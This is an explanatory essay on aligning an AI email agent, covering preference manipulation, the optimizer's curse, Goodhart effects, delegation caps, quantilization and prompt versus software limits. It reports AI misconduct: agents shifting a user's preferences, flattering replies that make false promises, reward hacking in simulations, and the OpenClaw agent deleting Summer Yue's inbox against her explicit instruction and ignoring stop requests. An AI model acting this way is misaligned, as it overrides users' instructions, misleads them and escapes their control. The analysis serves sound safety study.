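| Whose wishes count | Always show | Always hide | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
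| Dana's wishes in each week | 52 | 76 | hide |
| Her wishes at the start of the year | 52 | −260 | show |
| Her wishes at the end of the year | 52 | 104 | hide |

An agent that maximises the sum of her weekly satisfaction will accept four bad weeks to get 48 good ones, but only if it plans more than 28 weeks ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting in which the user can move from one state of mind to another but cannot change back. If the user's long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best average the agent can achieve without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

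Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. An agent that plans only for today could word its alerts dramatically so that Dana opens more of them. She would soon stop trusting them, but only an agent that planned further ahead would take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Judging everything by Dana's wishes at the start keeps the newsletter coming, but it can also hold her to wishes she no longer has. If she moved to another city and lost interest on her own, the agent would keep delivering it. Judging by the wishes she would have developed without the agent avoids this, but it rules out help she would welcome, such as help with breaking a habit she dislikes.

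Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Under one of their own proposals, a policy is acceptable only if, in every state of mind the user could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as the agent doing nothing. Always hiding the newsletter fails this test because, while Dana cares about the choir, she rates it far below leaving the newsletter alone. A line in the summary might pass. If she rates a week with that line at 1.5 while she cares and 0 once she doesn't, both ratings are higher than those for a week with the newsletter in her inbox, which are 1 and −2. But when the agent can only show or hide the newsletter, always showing it is the only policy that passes.

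### Preferences the user would endorse

Another proposal is for agents to serve the preferences a user endorses on reflection. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, describes assistants that work across a user's mail, chats and documents and aim for "endorsement later, not momentary impulse". They would ask the user days later what had been worthwhile, hold occasional interviews, and combine the answers with other evidence.

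This works well in some cases, such as the shop emails that Dana opens and then regrets opening. If the agent follows her later answers and hides the offers, and she loses interest in them, it has influenced her in a way she wanted both before and after the change.

The choir newsletter is a harder case. If the agent asks at the end of the year whether she is happy with how it has handled her mail, she says yes, and judged by her wishes at that point, hiding the newsletter was the better policy. But asking later isn't enough when the agent has influenced those wishes. Her endorsement would mean more if the agent first showed her some of the newsletters it had hidden, including the invitation to the summer concert, and more still if she had agreed to the rule before it took effect.

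Reflection doesn't always give one answer, either. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. Dana might likewise tell her agent to hide shop offers even if she asks for them, then ask for them in December. She might endorse either instruction on reflection. Forethought suggests a cooling-off period before sending an angry email, and the agent could use one here too, restoring the offers the next day if she still wanted them. The delay would filter out impulses, but it couldn't settle a lasting conflict between Dana's earlier rule and her current wishes.

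Forethought acknowledges that evidence of endorsement is hard to get. People may not know what they want or remember accurately what was useful, and a developer may already need a good system to collect the data for building one. Forethought also warns of "fallen angels", closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. An agent that hides mail for Dana's own good could become one if it inferred what she would want on reflection without ever checking with her.

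Carroll and colleagues raise a further problem, using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates the life. Suppose Dana's considered wish is to hear about every chance to serve on a committee. The agent passes on every invitation, she joins six committees, and by spring she wants nothing to do with any of them. She endorsed the rule, but the agent would now need to notice that following it had changed her mind.

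## Why more available actions make alignment harder

An agent that can only discard, defer or escalate messages has few ways to go wrong, and a shallow model of its user's preferences is often enough. Suppose the developer also lets it answer mail for a user named Dana. When a colleague asks whether the budget report will be ready by Friday, the agent can send any of a vast number of replies, and some of them promise things that Dana can't deliver.

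A larger action set could make the agent harder to align for three reasons. The agent has to know more to find the best action. It is more likely to choose an action because it has overestimated that action's value. And new actions can affect other people and what Dana sees in new ways. Fifty extra folders for filing mail would worsen the first two problems but hardly affect the third, which a single "send" button would make much worse.

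### How much more the agent has to know

If the agent learns by asking Dana which of two actions she prefers, it needs at least 2 answers to find the best of 3 actions and at least 99 to find the best of 100, because she has to reject every action except the best at least once. At half a minute per answer, 3 actions would take her at least one minute and 100 would take her at least about 50.

That growth is manageable, but agents also combine actions into sequences. The agents in *EmailBench* had 46 tools and up to 15 rounds. With one call per round, they could make about 9 × 10²⁴ different sequences of 15 calls, before counting details such as which message to move. Writing replies adds more possibilities. If ten words would fit at each of twenty positions, a twenty-word reply has 10²⁰ possible versions, too many to list, let alone compare.

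The agent can avoid most of these comparisons if Dana's preferences about different parts of a decision are independent. A meeting with ten possible times, five rooms and four lengths can be arranged in 200 ways, and finding the best one would take 199 comparisons. If the agent can choose the time, room and length separately, it needs only 9 + 4 + 3 = 16. This doesn't work when the parts interact, for example when the value of a free hour depends on the hours around it.

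An agent can also settle for a good action instead of the best one. If it draws 22 actions at random, there is about a 90% chance that at least one is in the top tenth, whether the full set has a hundred members or a billion. Finding the best of the 22 takes 21 comparisons. But even the top tenth of all twenty-word strings is mostly gibberish, so this works for replies only if something like a language model proposes sensible drafts first.

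Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, works out how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree on what is good. In this model, N parties judge M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1, and the parties exchange messages until their expected scores very probably differ by no more than ε. In the worst case, any method needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

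M × N² × log(1/ε)

Nayebi proves a higher bound for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message can shift the evidence only by a limited factor and the parties first bring their starting beliefs into line:

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

Here D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the parties' beliefs are at the start.

The formulas for these bounds include objectives, parties and states but not actions, so actions matter only if they are part of the state. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), includes them by defining a state in an assistance game as the state of the world combined with the person's action and the agent's. Increasing the agent's available actions from 3 to 100 then multiplies both D, the number of states, and the term D × ν by about 33.

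The proofs only show that some objectives are this hard to agree on, and Dana's preferences about her mail may be much simpler. Nayebi's point about rare events is more useful in practice. When there are many states and few samples, training includes too few examples of rare states with large losses. The letter about Dana's passport application was already too rare for an audit to catch. If the agent can also reply to such letters, forward them or fill in the form, it has more ways to mishandle them without having more examples to learn from. In the slides for a 2025 talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, Nayebi advises developers to either shrink the space of tasks or concentrate testing on its extreme cases.

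### Choosing the highest estimate

An agent that can't ask about every action has to estimate how good each one is. Even if its estimates are right on average, its estimate for the action it chooses will usually be too high, because choosing the highest estimate favours actions it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

To see how the number of actions matters, let the true value of each action be a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent's estimate is the true value plus an error, drawn independently from the same curve. Half the variation in its estimates is then error, so on average the chosen action is worth half its estimate. The rounded averages are:

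| Actions available | Agent's estimate of its choice | True value of its choice | True value of the best action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 2.04 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |

Regret nearly triples as the number of actions rises from 3 to 100, but so does the true value of what the agent does. Dana is better off with the 100-action agent, even though it misses more of what it could have achieved.

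The overestimate is largest when the options are about equally good. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the chosen option is 0.85 too high on average. With thirty such options, it is about 2 too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they raised their figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. With that spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

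*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the curse is an error in the estimate and need not make the decisions bad. In the table above, the agent can't do better than choose the action with the highest estimate, but it would be wrong to believe that estimate. A developer who used the agent's own estimates to compare a version with 3 actions to one with 100 would conclude that the extra actions add 2.35 per message, when they really add 1.17.

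The error becomes harmful when a second decision depends on the estimate, such as whether to ask Dana. Asking lets her pick the best action, so it is worthwhile on average if it costs less than the regret it removes. At a cost of 0.5, the agent with 3 actions should decide alone and the agent with 100 should ask. But an agent that takes its estimates at face value sees no regret to remove and thinks it already has an action worth 3.55, so it won't ask. (The comparison is generous to asking, since Dana would take much longer to choose among a hundred actions than among three.)

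### When some estimates are worse than others

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and use Bayes' rule to combine it with what the agent expected beforehand. In the example, this halves every estimate. The agent's expectations become accurate, but its choices stay the same because halving the estimates doesn't change their order.

The correction changes which option is chosen when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labeled accurately. The other nine held 45 coins each, but their labels could be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of these labels was 60. Anyone who picked the box with the highest label got 45 coins instead of 50.

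New actions put a triage agent in a similar position. It has seen Dana react to thousands of alerts, so it can estimate the value of an alert well. It has hardly ever forwarded a message for her, so its estimates of the value of forwarding are little more than guesses. Suppose it correctly values one familiar action at 1, and the developer adds new actions that are all worth 0 but come with an estimation error of standard deviation 1. Each new estimate has an 84% chance of falling below 1, and the agent keeps to the familiar action only if all of them do. With three new actions, the average true value of its choice falls from 1 to 0.60. With ten, it falls to 0.18.

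Extra actions do harm here even though no single error is extreme. An agent could avoid this harm by ignoring its estimates for the new actions, but only if it correctly judged how unreliable those estimates are, and it has rarely tried those actions.

### When extreme errors remove the gain

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve. They are more common when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. If an agent's errors are heavy-tailed and it compares many actions, the one it rates highest is probably one it has badly misjudged.

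A crude version of this uses the same bell curves as before, but the agent overrates one action in a hundred by so much that the action's true value doesn't affect the estimate. Whenever the set contains such an action, the agent picks it. These actions are worth 0 on average, the same as an action chosen at random.

| Actions available | Chance that none is wildly overrated | Average true value of the choice |
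|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.98 |
| 30 | 74% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.65 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.10 |

Extra actions help Dana until the agent has about thirty to choose from, and after that they hurt her. With 300, the agent does hardly better than if it chose at random. In practice it could do worse than that, because the actions it greatly overrates may be harmful, such as a reply that settles a dispute by accepting the other side's terms.

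Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X an independent error, and look only at outcomes whose score is at least t. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the true value a much lighter one, then as t rises,

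E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

If the error in an agent's scores has a much heavier tail than the true value, demanding ever higher scores eventually gains nothing over not selecting at all. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. Both tails matter for mail because the true stakes also vary enormously, so a very high estimate for a reply about a passport may be correct.

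Kwa and colleagues mainly studied a common safeguard in training language models. Developers reward the model for high scores but penalise it for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can behave as before almost all the time and very occasionally produce something with an enormous score. If one message in a thousand earns a score of 10,000, the average rises by 10 while 99.9% of the behaviour stays the same. A triage agent trained this way could look entirely normal in a sample of its decisions.

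The evidence that this happens is weak so far. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the programs that score a language model's outputs in training. The larger one's scores for text written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve, while its scores for random strings were more ambiguous. A deliberate search for strings with extreme scores reached only 2.24, compared with an average of about 0.33. The researchers infer that the errors probably have light tails too, but the reassuring half of their theory assumes that errors are independent of true values, which they don't expect to hold in practice. The models also scored only text, which is easier than estimating the consequences of an agent forwarding an email to the wrong person.

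### Copying Dana or maximising her approval

The number of available actions also affects how much the choice of training objective matters. In *Automated assistants*, another essay on Arbital, Christiano compares training a system to imitate the user, by predicting what she would do, with training it to give the response she would rate highest. He writes that the two are "essentially equivalent" when the space of responses is small and that they generally diverge otherwise.

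When the agent can only discard a message or escalate it, Dana gives a high rating to the action she would have chosen herself. An agent that knows the school wrote "Thursday" escalates the message under either method, because it has no third action that could please her more.

An agent that imitates Dana and one that maximises her expected rating can still act differently when they are unsure. With the figures used earlier, discarding a message that has a 10% chance of mattering loses 10 minutes on average, while escalating it loses 3. Dana can tell which messages matter, so she would discard nine out of ten like it. An imitator that picks her most likely action discards them all, while the rating maximiser correctly escalates them all. Christiano makes the same point about weak predictors, whose best guess at what someone would do may be a very poor action.

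An agent has many more options when it writes a reply. If a colleague asked Dana whether the budget report would be ready by Friday, she would write that Monday is more likely because she is waiting for figures from another team. An agent that imitates her well would write something similar. An agent that maximises her approval searches all possible replies for the one she would rate highest. She rates replies in the evening from a one-line summary, and "Reassured your colleague about Friday" sounds better than "Told your colleague the report will be late". The agent therefore promises the report for Friday, and Dana doesn't find out until that day, when she can't keep the promise.

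*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a formula that fits this case. It splits the learned reward r into true acceptability, q, and a spurious feature, s, which people happened to reward but which doesn't make an output acceptable:

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

Suppose an agent's reward for a reply is 0.7q + 0.3s, where q is the reply's quality and s is how pleasant it sounds. An honest reply with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.62, while a reassuring one with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 gets 0.69, so the agent sends the worse reply. Pleasantness can vary much less when the agent can only discard or escalate a message. When it can choose from a large range of replies, at least one will almost always sound extremely pleasant.

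An agent that imitates Dana's replies poorly may copy her confident tone without the facts that justified it, and tell a client that the contract is in the post because she often writes that. Christiano concludes that imitation is risky for weak predictors and maximising approval is risky for strong ones, because strong predictors can find responses that people rate highly for bad reasons. Most real systems are strong in some respects and weak in others, and he writes that he doesn't know how to get the benefits of both methods.

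### A test with simulated traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the effect of a finer set of actions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), before language-model agents existed in their current form. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulations: road traffic, COVID response, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They gave the agents nine flawed proxies for the designers' goals and varied how capable the agents were.

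In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled the acceleration of some cars. Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then made the step smaller without changing the model's size. As the agent's control became finer, its proxy score stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. The agent used the extra precision for behaviour that the designers didn't want but the proxy didn't penalise.

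The paper's clearest example of a proxy failing came from making the model larger. The designers wanted short journeys and low acceleration, but one proxy rewarded high average speed. Small models merged their cars onto a motorway, slightly slowing the traffic already on it. Larger models stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys. Across the nine proxies, the true reward dropped for five as models grew, and for four of those it dropped suddenly.

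The traffic result on finer actions comes from one simulation with small networks, and it concerns more gradations of a single action. The equivalent for an inbox agent would be letting it snooze messages to the minute instead of the hour. Letting it send mail is a bigger change, and the traffic result offers little evidence about that. A closer test for Dana's case would be to give one language model the same inbox and the same metric, first with three tools and then with forty-six, and count how often it acted against her wishes with each set.

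Limiting an agent to a few actions doesn't guarantee alignment either. Gemini had only one triage tool when it archived the four billing complaints.

### Actions with new kinds of effect

The arguments so far treat actions as interchangeable options, each with a value, and leave out that a new action can make different facts about the user matter. Once the agent can forward mail, whom Dana trusts with a secret becomes one of the most important things to know about her. Her reactions to archived messages and alerts contain no information about this, because neither action ever revealed a secret.

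| New action | What the agent now has to know | Why Dana may not notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | What she is willing to promise, and to whom | The recipient thinks she wrote it |
| Forward | What is confidential, and from whom | The original stays where it was |
| Unsubscribe | What she will want to read next year | The messages never arrive |
| Create a filter | Which future messages the rule will catch | The mail service applies it without the agent |

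A filter also repeats an agent's mistakes. If an agent wrongly archives a message from an outside service that a school uses to send notices, the mistake affects only that message. But if it creates a filter to archive everything from that service, every new notice will be wrongly archived too, and a later, better version of the agent may never see them.

An agent that can reply to and forward mail affects people who never agreed to use it. A user can restore an invitation that the agent archived by mistake, but if the agent declines it, the host may give the user's place to someone else, and an apology won't necessarily get it back. The host's preferences, such as wanting an honest answer, also start to matter once the agent does more than sort mail.

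In Nayebi's terms, one new action can add objectives, parties and states at once. Suppose an agent at first has to agree only with Dana about one objective, saving her time. The number of objectives, M, is 1, the number of parties including the agent, N, is 2, and M × N² is 4. If the agent can also reply to messages, it may have to agree with Dana and a colleague about her time, her privacy and her promises, so M and N are both 3 and M × N² is 27. This comparison shows only the direction of the change, because the bound gives only a rate of growth and most colleagues need no more than an honest answer.

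New actions can also disable safeguards that worked for the old ones. When an agent archives an important message, the sender may write again, which gives Dana a second chance to hear of it. If the agent can also reply, it can thank the sender, say that Dana is looking into the matter, and archive the message. Suppose the agent wrongly archives 20 important messages a year and 40% of the senders normally write again. Eight of these mistakes then produce a follow-up. If polite replies reduce the rate to 10%, only two do. A metric that rewards quick replies and an empty inbox would favour replying and archiving, even if the agent has no intention to conceal anything.

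Effects like this come from pairs of actions, so testing each action separately won't reveal them. Four actions form 6 pairs, and 46 tools form 1,035. Most pairs are harmless, but someone has to identify the harmful ones before the agent tries them.

### The case for more actions

A perfectly aligned agent never loses by having more options, because it can always ignore the new ones. If A is the old action set, B is a larger set that contains it, and V is the true value to Dana,

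max V over B ≥ max V over A

The same holds for an agent that is unsure what Dana wants, provided its probabilities are right. It chooses the action with the highest expected value, and adding an action can't lower that maximum. On this view, the problem is bad estimates and bad proxies, and removing actions can reduce the harm but doesn't correct them.

The inequality assumes that having an option changes nothing else, which can be false when other people know about the option. If Dana's colleagues learn that her agent can accept meetings, they may send it more requests and word them to suit the agent. An agent that can't accept meetings couldn't give in to these requests. The argument also leaves out the time it takes to search a larger set of actions.

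Extra actions often make good service possible. Dana was unlikely to reply in time about the budget meeting, so asking her was worthwhile only because the agent could also ask her colleague to wait.

Language models also have broad knowledge of what people want, which they can apply to each new action. An agent doesn't need to ask Dana whether to answer a condolence letter with a joke. On PEARL's calendar conflicts, GPT-5 did much better than random guessing even though it learned little about the individual users. Such general knowledge can rule out most of a hundred possible actions before the agent needs any personal information, which greatly weakens the argument based on the number of comparisons.

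It helps less with the optimizer's curse. Some of a model's errors affect all its options equally and so don't change the ranking, for example if it overrates everything it could do about a certain message. If half the variance of the error in the first table were shared like this, the regret with 100 actions would fall from 0.73 to 0.46. But other errors affect only one type of action. If a model overrates reassuring replies, the more of them it drafts, the more likely it is that one ranks first.

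An agent also can't predict all the effects of its new actions from general knowledge. Language models are trained on plenty of text that treats medical information as private, so an agent is unlikely to forward a letter from Dana's hospital to her whole team. But it can't infer from that text whether her manager has heard about the operation. If it declines a meeting on her behalf and mentions the appointment to be polite, it may tell him something she has spent weeks keeping from him.

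Whether Dana gains from a new action therefore depends on how often the agent uses it well and how bad its mistakes are. Say she gets 20 messages a day, and the agent could save her 5 minutes each on two of them by replying. It also sends a wrong reply to one message in 200, or one every ten days. If a wrong reply takes her an hour to put right, she loses an average of 6 minutes a day to mistakes and comes out 4 minutes ahead. If it typically loses her a client, a loss equivalent to 600 minutes, she ends up 50 minutes a day worse off.

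## Limiting what the agent may do

If an agent's replies lose Dana 50 minutes a day, she is better off with an agent that can't send mail. The developer chooses which actions the agent can take, and can limit them to account for its known faults. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, which is how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different.

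### A cap on urgency

In economist Bengt Holmström's model of delegation, a principal (the person in charge) decides which options to offer a better-informed agent and can't use payments to change what the agent wants. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates the model before changing one of its assumptions.

Suppose each message has a right level of urgency, θ, between 0 and 1, and every level is equally likely. A message at 0 can go straight to the archive, and one at 1 should make Dana's phone ring even in silent mode. The agent knows θ but prefers the level θ + b, perhaps because its training penalised missed messages too heavily. If it treats a message as having urgency a, Dana's loss is (a − θ)². For b = 0.2, her expected losses are:

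| Rule | What the agent does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No freedom | Gives every message 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Full freedom | Gives every message 0.2 too much | 0.040 |
| Cap at 0.8 | Adds 0.2, but never goes above 0.8 | 0.029 |

The best rule is a cap at 1 − b. A cap of c affects only messages with θ above c − b, and gives them all the level c. The best single level for a group of messages is their average θ, which for this group is (c − b + 1)/2. Setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b. With b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and affects messages with θ between 0.6 and 1. These messages add 0.005 to the expected loss, and the rest add 0.024.

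The figure for full freedom assumes that the agent can go above 1. If the scale stops at 1, the expected loss is 0.035, so the cap still helps. The larger the bias b, the lower the cap should be. Once b exceeds 0.5, the principal should ignore the agent and give every message 0.5.

An agent that understates urgency by 0.2 needs a floor at 0.2. For a triage agent, a floor could allow it to put a message in the summary but not to discard it. This protects the user from wrongly discarded messages, which are harder to notice than needless alerts.

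### What the model leaves out

A bias can be harmless when the agent has only a few distinct actions, as real triage agents do. Suppose the right level for each message is 0 (discard), 0.5 (defer to the summary) or 1 (escalate), and the agent can choose only those three levels. With a bias of 0.2, it would prefer 0.7 for a message that belongs in the summary, but it chooses 0.5 because that is closer to 0.7 than 1 is. Anesi and Seidmann's results imply that three equally spaced options give the principal exactly what she wants if the bias is at most 0.25. This fits the traffic simulation in which finer control lowered the true reward.

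The best rule also depends on which messages arrive. An example in *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) amounts to a mailbox where half the messages deserve an urgency score of 0.4 and half deserve 0.9, with an agent that overstates urgency by 0.1. If the agent may choose only 0.4 or 0.9, it always chooses correctly. Even the best cap, 0.9, lets it give the less urgent messages 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.005. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that an unbroken range of options is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, but only under certain conditions.

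A developer may not know which messages a new user will get. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest loss on the worst possible message. With b = 0.2, the smallest loss any fixed rule can guarantee is 0.04. Full freedom achieves this, and so does the cap at 0.8, because its largest error is also 0.2. Dana therefore gives up nothing in the worst case by keeping the cap.

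He and colleagues find that a partly random rule does better. It always offers one low default level, never offers the levels just above it, and sometimes offers a higher range with randomly chosen limits. This lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.17 when b is 0.5, but only from 0.040 to 0.039 when b is 0.2. Because of the gap above the default, the agent departs from it only when a message is clearly more urgent. A triage agent could similarly put mail in the summary by default and have no option between that and an alert.

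These models also assume that the agent knows exactly how urgent each message is, but a real agent's errors vary. If an agent always overstated urgency by 0.2, the developer could subtract 0.2 from its scores. This correction would fail if the agent anticipated it and overstated by 0.4. Under a cap, the agent has no reason to do this, because inflating its scores further gains it nothing.

Finally, urgency is a single scale, but actions in a mailbox, such as deleting a letter and sending a rude reply, differ in kind. Squared error also doesn't capture whether Dana can reverse them. Practical limits have to account for both the kind of action and whether she can undo it.

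### Five practical limits

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, never delete | Permanent loss of mail | Storage and cluttered searches | Messages Dana never looks for |
| Draft, never send | Unwanted promises and leaks | Time to read each draft | Errors she overlooks |
| Delay actions and allow undo | Mistakes she spots in time | Slower service | Mistakes while she is away |
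| Require approval for named actions | Unwanted uses of those actions | Interruptions | Harm from other actions |
| Cap bulk changes | Mass errors | Slower clean-ups | A single serious mistake |

Banning deletion has little downside for Dana, but it helps only when she has a reason to search for a message. If other people mention 40% of the important messages the agent archives, she can recover those, but she has no reason to search for the other 60%.

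Letting the agent draft replies but not send them gives up more of the time it saves. In the earlier example, the agent saved Dana 5 minutes on each of two replies a day and sent a wrong reply every ten days. Suppose she now spends a minute checking each draft and catches 90% of the wrong ones. If an uncaught mistake loses her 600 minutes, she gains about 2 minutes a day instead of losing 50. If it loses her 60 minutes, she gains about 7 a day instead of 4. Letting the agent send replies itself is better only if a wrong one loses her less than about 22 minutes. The limit no longer protects her if she starts approving drafts without reading them.

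*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes cases for and against requiring a person to approve each message an agent sends. A client of the consultant Breeanna Whitehead wanted to automate messages to investors. The software drafted them well but couldn't tell when a funder was losing interest, so a person had to decide whether to send each one. By contrast, Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe had an agent arrange his dry-cleaning. It exchanged emails with the cleaner, agreed a time and checked a doorbell camera to confirm the pick-up. The agent would have saved Greenstein much less effort if he had needed to approve every email.

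An agent banned from sending mail can still reach other people by inviting them to a calendar event or creating a filter that forwards future messages, so the ban has to cover those actions too.

Delaying an action gives Dana a chance to cancel it, but the delay must be long enough for her to look. Suppose she checks her mail every 100 minutes on average and is equally likely to check in any given minute. A ten-minute delay gives her about a 10% chance of seeing the action in time, while a four-hour delay gives her about 91%. Four hours is fine for declining a meeting next month but too long for confirming one this afternoon. The agent could vary the delay with the deadline, and ask her when there isn't time for a useful delay and the question is worth the interruption.

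If approval is required only for listed actions, the agent can freely use any tool the developer forgets to list, such as a new one for creating filters. It is safer to list what the agent may do without approval and require approval for everything else. The rules can also cover combinations of actions. For example, the agent could need approval to archive any message it has answered itself, so that it can't reply to an important request and then archive it without the user knowing.

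A cap on bulk changes limits the harm from unforeseen failures. If the agent normally discards 100 messages a day, a cap of 150 will rarely affect it but will stop a malfunctioning agent before it empties the inbox. The cap has to count changes over time, because an agent can archive hundreds of messages one by one. A cap can't prevent the loss of a single important message, such as Dana's passport letter.

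### Choosing from ordinary behaviour

Developers can't list every harmful reply in advance, so quantilization limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the institute where she worked, quotes her example of an agent that might crash the stock market if told only to make money there, because its goal doesn't count a crash as a loss.

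A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as replies that Dana might plausibly write. It ranks them by a proxy score, keeps the best fraction, q, and picks one of those at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's main result. If ordinary behaviour includes action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability

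Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor. Suppose Dana deletes 1% of letters from unfamiliar offices, archives 19% and keeps 80%, and the proxy rewards an emptier inbox by ranking deletion first and archiving second. An agent that maximises the proxy deletes every letter. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 deletes 10% and archives 90%. Deleting 10% is still far too many, but it is ten times Dana's own rate instead of a hundred.

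To see how to choose q, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely replies to a client, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 minutes saved. The highest-scoring reply also commits Dana to terms that will lose her 600 minutes, a loss the proxy doesn't count.

| Agent picks at random from | Average score | Chance of the harmful reply | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 4.4 |
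| The top 400 | 8.0 | 0.25% | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| The top 100 | 9.5 | 1% | 6 | 3.5 |
| The top 10 | 9.95 | 10% | 60 | −50 |
| Only the top one | 10 | 100% | 600 | −590 |

The agent would be imitating Dana if it picked from all the replies, and maximising the proxy if it picked only the top one. Here it does best by picking from roughly the top third. If harmful replies were rarer in ordinary behaviour, it could safely be more selective.

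In general, if the harm that the proxy overlooks averages k under ordinary behaviour, a quantilizer's expected value is at least

E[U] − k/q

where E[U] is the average proxy score of the actions it keeps. Carey shows that this holds when the proxy can overrate actions but never underrates them. Otherwise, ordinary behaviour may look harmless on average only because a few excellent actions make up for some bad ones. A quantilizer may keep the bad actions and drop the excellent ones, perhaps a frank apology that the proxy scores poorly. If there is no limit to how far the proxy can err in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

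The guarantee also weakens if an agent applies the rule separately to each step of a task. With q = 0.5, a particular sequence of 15 steps could become about 33,000 (2¹⁵) times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. To keep the limit at a factor of two, the agent would have to rank whole sequences and choose from the better half.

Carey tested quantilization in three simulations with misleading proxies: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three. The robot, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers every time, but they clearly beat simple imitation only with the robot, when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tests. A triage agent with only a small set of Dana's past replies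 would face a similar difficulty, since the top 1% of 300 emails is only three.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Some limits exist only as sentences in the agent's input. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, relied on one in February 2026. Goldman reports that she was running an agent called OpenClaw on her own Mac mini, and that it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. When she tried it on her real inbox, it deleted her emails, according to her posts, which are reproduced in the Hindustan Times article *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

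Yue told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting mail anyway. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes. Goldman writes that Yue lost her entire inbox, but the agent reported afterwards that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the input grows too long, the framework replaces older parts with a shorter version. Yue believed her instruction disappeared in this step. She was less sure why the agent then went ahead. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that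 she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is consistent with her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction and the model could have given the same answer without the original in its context.

The agent also wrote a new rule into a file called MEMORY.md, requiring her approval before any bulk operation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in this file effectively survives compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but the model may still fail to follow it, and the agent can edit the file.

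### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

The model's output can't override a software limit. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her mail but not to change it, the mail service would have rejected every attempt to delete a message, even after the agent lost the instruction. A cap on bulk changes would have let some deletions through and blocked the rest.

The same distinction applies to stopping an agent. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, the program itself would have responded to that one word, while a longer plea went to the model as more text to interpret.

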